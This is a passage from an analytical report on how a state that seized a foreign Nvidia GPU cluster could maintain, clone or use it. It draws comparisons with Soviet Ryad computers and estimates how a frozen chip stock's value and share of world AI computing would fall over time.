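The best evidence on what held the bloc back comes from Poland. The Polish ES-1032 had the same architecture as the other Ryad computers, but its designers used chips from Texas Instruments instead of the Soviet versions. Its processor, memory and input-output channels fit in one cabinet, while the comparable Soviet models needed three. This suggests that chip quality mattered more than the choice between copying and original design. Soviet rules forbade foreign components that had no Soviet equivalent, so there was a long argument in Moscow before officials accepted the machine into the Ryad family.

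### Could anyone clone a modern GPU?

The bloc's factories had to imitate many simple chips. To copy an Nvidia GPU, a factory would have to imitate one extremely complicated package.

| | IBM-compatible computer of the 1970s | Blackwell GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | Many chips, often with ten gates or fewer | Two large chips with about 208 billion transistors in total |
| Memory | Mostly tiny magnetic rings on separate boards | Eight HBM stacks in the same package as the processor |
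| Usual repair | Replace a board or one chip | Replace the whole GPU module |
| Low-level code | The maker of a copy could write its own | The GPU accepts only code that Nvidia has signed |

There is no source on the host state's own chips to compare with the Soviet case, so the following is inferred from how the hardware is made. To clone one of the cluster's chips exactly, a company would first have to recover the design by removing the chip's layers one at a time and photographing billions of transistors and the wires between them. That would be slow, but manufacturing is the bigger obstacle. TSMC prints the finest layers of these chips with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. A factory with older equipment would have to redesign the chip around larger or differently shaped transistors, and the result would be a new chip that was probably slower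 and hotter.

The cloner would also need HBM and advanced packaging. An HBM stack is made of thin memory chips joined by thousands of vertical connections. Advanced packaging connects the stacks to the processors through much finer wiring than an ordinary circuit board has. A fault in one stack or connection can ruin an otherwise good package. Soviet engineers could add a transistor to a chip and still use it in the same socket, but a GPU has hardly any parts that a cloner could alter separately.

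Signed firmware would be a smaller problem for a cloner than for the owner of a real Nvidia GPU, because a cloner could leave the signature check out of its own chip. The cloner would still need working firmware, and Nvidia's might not run on hardware that differed in detail. The Ryad designers had to write their own microcode, the stored steps by which a processor carries out each instruction, because their circuits ran at different speeds from IBM's. In 1980 the CIA noticed that IBM was moving more of its operating system into proprietary microcode, and expected the bloc to try to steal it. Soviet engineers could write new microcode for a Ryad, but the signature check on a seized GPU stops its new owner from running firmware they wrote themselves.

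A functional duplicate would be more realistic than a clone. It would be a different chip that could run programs written for CUDA, much as a Ryad ran programs written for IBM computers. AMD already offers tools that convert CUDA source code for its own GPUs. But a functional duplicate, like China's existing AI chips, would be no use for repairing Nvidia servers.

Neither Gulf state is known to have a factory that could make such a chip. A host state could more easily copy fans, brackets, hoses, cold plates and simple circuit boards. These are closer in difficulty to what the bloc's factories could make, and having them would keep some servers running that would otherwise be idle for lack of a cheap part.

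### China is closer to the Soviet position

China resembles the Soviet bloc more than a Gulf state does, because it has a large electronics industry and limited access to the best foreign chipmaking equipment. But Chinese companies such as Huawei sell accelerators they designed themselves, not clones of Nvidia's. They face the choice the bloc faced in the 1960s. If they make their chips compatible with CUDA, customers can move existing programs more easily, but the companies have to follow every change Nvidia makes. Building their own software lets them design as they like, but they have to persuade programmers to rewrite their work.

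The Polish ES-1032 suggests that neither choice would make up for worse transistors or a shortage of HBM. Customers of Soviet factories had to accept whatever the planners assigned, but a Chinese AI company can compare a domestic chip with a legally bought or smuggled Nvidia GPU, and complain or switch if the service is bad. The Soviet record is therefore a poor guide to how well China will support its own accelerators.

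The Soviet lesson that still applies to a host state is that having the machines and the software doesn't provide a repair service. Somebody has to stock parts, train technicians and keep the computer room cool. This work should be easier at one site with 32,000 identical GPUs than it was for thousands of computers scattered from East Berlin to Tashkent. The government would also give its only large AI cluster high priority, treating it more like a KGB computer than like the one in Uzbekistan.

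## How fast would a frozen stock of chips lose its value?

A frozen stock is a set of chips that its owner never adds to or replaces. If the world's AI computing kept growing at its recent rate, the stock's share of it would fall by about 94 percent in three years, even if no GPU broke. But a seized cluster could still do most of the work it did before the cut-off, and newer models would probably let it do that work better.

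How much value the chips lose therefore depends on the measure. Their total computing power falls only as they break, and with cannibalization about three quarters of the cluster could still be working after three years at the high failure rate. Their energy efficiency stays the same but falls behind that of newer chips. Their share of the world's AI computing falls fastest, because everyone else keeps buying chips.

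### How much better each generation gets

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that the speed of GPUs in 16-bit arithmetic, which is common in AI, doubled every 1.43 years from the mid-2000s through 2025. At that rate, if the cluster's GPUs were the best available at the cut-off, the best new GPU would be about 4 times as fast after three years and 11 times as fast after five.

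GPU memory improved much more slowly than arithmetic speed. Its size and bandwidth (how fast it feeds data to the processor) doubled every 3.3 to 3.4 years, so GPUs three years newer would have slightly less than twice as much of each. Generating answers depends mostly on bandwidth, so the old GPUs would fall behind more slowly in this work than in work that depends mostly on arithmetic speed.

The latest data suggest the opposite. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity for agentic inference, in which a model works through a long task in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity in 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. The inference index also counts memory and communication between chips, which have apparently improved more than arithmetic in the newest systems. By this measure, a cluster of 72-GPU racks might lose value more slowly than one of eight-GPU servers, because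 its GPUs already have fast connections to many others, but this is a guess.

New GPUs also do more work with the same electricity. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that power consumption per GPU doubled only about every 15 years, so 16-bit work per watt doubled roughly every 1.6 years. Work per dollar grew more slowly, doubling about every two years, because prices rose faster than power consumption. The table compares recent generations, using Epoch AI's sales data for the A100 and H100 and Nvidia's specifications for the B200.

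| GPU | 8-bit speed, H100 = 1 | Power | Work per watt, H100 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 0.32 | 400 watts | 0.55 |
| H100, Hopper (2022) | 1 | 700 watts | 1 |
| B200, Blackwell (2024) | About 2.5 | 1,000 watts | About 1.8 |
| Rubin (2026) | | | 3 to 4, if past gains continue |

The Rubin row is a projection. Its low end assumes another 1.8-fold gain, matching each of the last two generations, and its high end assumes the long-run trend continues. Nvidia had only recently started shipping Rubin chips in autumn 2026, according to Epoch AI.

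Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*, a December 2025 essay by the lawyer Mihir Kshirsagar, cites a far higher efficiency estimate from a Silicon Data index, which puts Blackwell chips at roughly 25 times the efficiency of the older ones. A gain that large can't come from improvements in the chips' arithmetic alone, and the figure probably describes whole racks running the kind of model that suits them best.

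Many buyers already use chips that are a few years behind. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimated how far the GPUs that restricted countries may buy lag behind unrestricted ones, and found that proposed changes to US export rules could shrink the gap from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold. At one doubling every 1.43 years, a 3.54-fold gap takes about two and a half years to develop. A Blackwell cluster frozen for that long would be roughly as far behind, GPU for GPU, as the best chips a Chinese company could buy under the proposed rules.

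### When a chip drops out of frontier training

Epoch AI has measured how long chip designs stay in use for training frontier models, which it defines as those among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. This "frontier lifespan" runs from a chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. For Nvidia's V100 and newer designs, the median is 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5. For older designs, it is 2.6 years.

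The figure of 3.9 is based on only five chip designs. Epoch AI left out any chip that had trained a frontier model in the previous seven months, since companies might use it again. Developers usually publish a model weeks or months after they finish training it, so the real lifespans are slightly shorter. But they could be longer if someone trains another frontier model on a chip that Epoch AI treats as finished.

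Blackwell GPUs began shipping in late 2024, so a median lifespan would end in the second half of 2028. The shortest lifespan in the range would end in early 2027 and the longest in spring 2029.

This estimate is generous for a frozen cluster because it describes a chip design rather than a fixed stock of chips. A company that trains a frontier model on three-year-old chips can use several times as many as it had at first, while the host state would have only the ones it seized.

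The reference cluster would be too small for frontier training from the start. Its 32,000 Blackwell GPUs do about as much 8-bit arithmetic as 80,000 H100s. The largest data center in the world was that size in August 2024, and the record has doubled every seven months since, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, the largest site would have had the equivalent of more than a million H100s by late 2026, about 14 times the reference cluster's capacity.

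The computing used to train frontier language models has grown even faster, about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. The largest training run Epoch knew of at the time was for Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, which took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Assuming the reference cluster averaged 40 percent of its top speed, it would need about six months for a run of that size. A run five times as large, the size expected a year later if the trend holds, would take two and a half years.

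### The shrinking share

If the world's computing capacity grows by a factor of G each year and a stock of chips stays the same, the stock's share of that capacity after t years is 1/G^t of what it was. If a fraction a of the remaining chips also fails each year, the share is also multiplied by (1 − a)^t.

The best current value of G is probably Epoch AI's 2.6. It measures growth in capacity over a single year, in 8-bit arithmetic, so it isn't a long-run average or a count of chips. Other estimates are close to it:

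- The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023.
- The world's total stock of AI computing tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI.
- An older Epoch AI estimate put the growth of total capacity at 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

When chip sales grow at a steady rate for several years, the total stock ends up growing at about the same rate.

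The table shows what would remain of the cluster's starting share.

| Years after the cut-off | World grows 2.6-fold a year, no GPUs die | 2.6-fold, 9% of GPUs die a year | 4.6-fold (agentic inference), no GPUs die | Growth slows to 1.5-fold, no GPUs die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 35% | 22% | 67% |
| 2 | 15% | 12% | 5% | 44% |
| 3 | 5.7% | 4.3% | 1.0% | 30% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.05% | 13% |

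GPU failures would hardly affect the host state's share of the world's computing power. Losing 9 percent of the GPUs every year for three years lowers that share about as much as three and a half months of the world's growth. Good repair work would protect the cluster's output but could do almost nothing for the state's position relative to other countries. To keep its share constant, the state would have to add the equivalent of 51,000 Blackwell GPUs in the first year alone, compared with 2,880 to replace failed ones in the high-failure case.

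The world's AI chips had passed the equivalent of 15 million H100s by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). If that capacity grew 2.6-fold a year, the reference cluster would make up about 1/500 of it at the end of 2026 and about 1/8,600 three years later.

The growth rate is the least certain part of this calculation. Epoch AI sees signs of a slowdown in chip sales, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before the release of Nvidia's Rubin chips. If growth fell to 1.5-fold a year, the cluster would still have nearly a third of its original share after three years.

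### What old chips rent for

Investors have been arguing about how quickly GPUs lose value, because the rate affects the reported profits of the largest technology companies. A company spreads the cost of a GPU over the years it expects to use it, and records each year's share as depreciation. In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry accused the big cloud companies of overstating the useful lives of their chips, and estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028.

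Kshirsagar made a similar case a month later, arguing that Nvidia releases new chips faster than buyers can absorb the old ones, so rents fall until they barely cover running costs. He also argued that a data center with limited power would replace old chips with new ones that earn several times as much from the same electricity. Prices at the time supported his argument. H100s rented for $2.10 an hour, down about 70 percent from their peak, and A100s rented for $1.35.

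Ma (2025), in *What happens to old AI chips?*, however, reported arguments from the research firm Alpine Macro that older chips would hold their value. The firm argued that better software had made the A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch, that demand was growing for inference, which rarely needs the newest chips, and that China would buy whatever chips it could get.

Since then, prices have mostly not moved as the skeptics expected. The H100 figures below come from Zeoli's *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (2026) and, for October 2026, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

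| Date | H100 rent per hour | Kind of price |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | Over $8 | Rental |
| Mid-2024 | $4.77 | Spot |
| Early 2025 | $3.60 | Spot |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contract |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | One-year contract |
| September 2026 | $2.75 | Spot |
| October 2026 | $2.74 | Actual transactions |
| October 2026 | $3.53 | Median advertised price |

Rents rose more for newer chips. From January to October 2026, they went up 160 percent for the H200 and 120 percent for the B200, according to figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Even the A100 cost more than at the start of the year. In September, used B200s sold for 158 percent of their launch price, according to Silicon Data figures in TecnoAndroid's *NVIDIA B200*.

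Exact prices are somewhat unreliable, though. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives an implied rent of $10.85 an hour for a B300 in late November, while another tracker gave $7.19 at about the same time.

The A100 is the best evidence that customers will keep paying to use old chips. In August 2026 the cloud company CoreWeave said it had signed a contract for A100s that runs into 2029, nine years after the chip's launch, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. Zeoli puts the A100's current rent at $1.02 to $1.58 an hour and the cash cost of running one at about $0.40 an hour, of which $0.05 is power. Amazon charged $4.10 an hour when it first offered the chip. Owners therefore earn much less than in 2020 but still make money.

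Other old chips lasted about as long. The K80 left the Google and Microsoft clouds after about seven years, and Microsoft retired the V100 after eight. Google shut down its last P100s, a 2016 design, in September 2026. Zeoli says none of them were retired because the chips had stopped working. SMM's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates* reports that a provider in China recently quoted a five-year lease on 128 H100 servers at about $2 per GPU-hour, though nobody had signed it when the article appeared. That lease would run until the H100 was about nine years old.

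CoreWeave, Nvidia and Andreessen Horowitz all profit when people believe that GPUs keep their value. Rents are also high because new chips are scarce, and they could fall again if supply caught up, as they did in 2025. Current rents are better evidence that old GPUs can do useful work than of what customers will pay for that work in the future.

Few foreign customers would dare to rent from a seized cluster, so the rental market would matter to the host state mainly as a comparison. Kshirsagar's point about electricity would also matter less to the state than to a cloud company. At an assumed 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the reference cluster's 75 to 90 megawatts would cost roughly $33 million to $39 million a year. That is about 13 cents an hour for each GPU, or 2 percent of the lower B300 rent. After three years, new GPUs would do the same computation with about a quarter of the power, but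 the host state would have none to replace the old ones with. It would have little reason to switch the cluster off unless the country ran short of electricity.

### Better models on the same chips

The same GPUs become more useful when somebody releases a better model that runs on them. According to Epoch AI, the price of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. A frozen cluster would not get all of this gain, because some of it comes from newer chips and some from companies cutting their profit margins. But work per dollar on Nvidia's GPUs has improved only about 1.4-fold a year, so newer chips probably account for a small part of even the 9-fold drop.

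Suppose better models and software cut the computing needed for an answer of a given quality by a factor of 2.6 each year, a deliberately cautious figure. If 9 percent of the GPUs fail each year, then after three years the cluster could produce about 13 times as many answers of that quality as it could at the cut-off.

The host state could get many of these models for free, because developers of open-weight models let anyone download them. A copy made in another country would work as well as one from the developer. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones, such as OpenAI's, since January 2026, a slightly wider gap than in October 2025. Epoch AI expects smaller and cheaper models to quickly match what the largest can do today, which would help a cluster that is losing GPUs.

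The gains depend on software. A frozen cluster might be unable to run new versions of AI frameworks by 2028 or 2029, after which its staff would have to adapt each new model to the old software. Some of the gains come from software written for a particular chip. In October 2026, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that GPUs now last eight years or more instead of about four, partly because of continuous software updates (*Nvidia*, 2026). A cluster seized early in its life would miss more of those updates than one whose software had already matured.

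New number formats could also make the chips less valuable. The Blackwell generation was the first with built-in support for 4-bit and 6-bit numbers, as Del Sozzo and colleagues describe. A model in 4-bit form takes half the memory of the same model in 8-bit form, but owners of H100s have to convert it to a format their chips support or run it more slowly. A Blackwell cluster would face the same problem if developers moved to a format that only later chips could handle.

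The opposite risk is that open-weight developers stop publishing. The host state would still have the models it had already downloaded, and could use the cluster to adapt them to its own language and data.

### What the cluster would still be good for

The cluster would lose its value for frontier training first. The host state could train respectable models of its own for years, especially since better methods reduce the computing needed for a given result, but they would fall further behind the best models each year. If the state seized the cluster for prestige or technological leadership, the cluster would lose most of its value within two or three years.

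The cluster could serve open models to the population for much longer. If 24,000 GPUs still worked after three years, and each produced 1,000 tokens (words or word fragments) per second with a large open model, the cluster could produce about 2 trillion tokens a day, or 59,000 for each of Saudi Arabia's roughly 35 million residents. The real speed is probably higher. TecnoAndroid cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that running the model DeepSeek R1 on B200s costs about €0.20 per million tokens. At 1,000 tokens per second, a B200 would then cost only €0.72 an hour, which is presumably too low.

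That would be ample for chatbots, translation and tutoring, but perhaps not for AI agents that write software or process documents all day. If each agent needed 10 million tokens a day, which is a guess, the cluster could support about 200,000 of them. Demand from agents is also growing quickly, so operators might have to ration the service even if the cluster produced as much as before.

How well the chips hold their value for military and intelligence work depends on the task. A ministry's own needs determine how many phone calls it transcribes, documents it translates or satellite images it searches, so chips that could do this work at the cut-off can still do it five years later. An isolated cluster also suits secret work. Cyber operations are more competitive, because the other side's tools keep improving. In October 2026, the best open-weight model was 6 to 7 months behind the closed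 ones in cyber skills, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The host state's defenders would start that far behind, and they would have less computing power to search for weaknesses than a rival that had kept buying GPUs.

Frozen chips should hold their value well for scientific computing if they suit the work. Many simulations in physics and engineering need 64-bit arithmetic, and chips' speed at it has doubled only every 2.05 to 3.79 years because Nvidia has prioritized AI. A frozen chip that is good at 64-bit work therefore falls behind newer chips slowly. But the B300 was built for AI and is probably weak at 64-bit work, so a national weather service might get more from an older cluster of A100s. Work that can use 32-bit numbers, or that replaces simulations with AI models, would run well on either.
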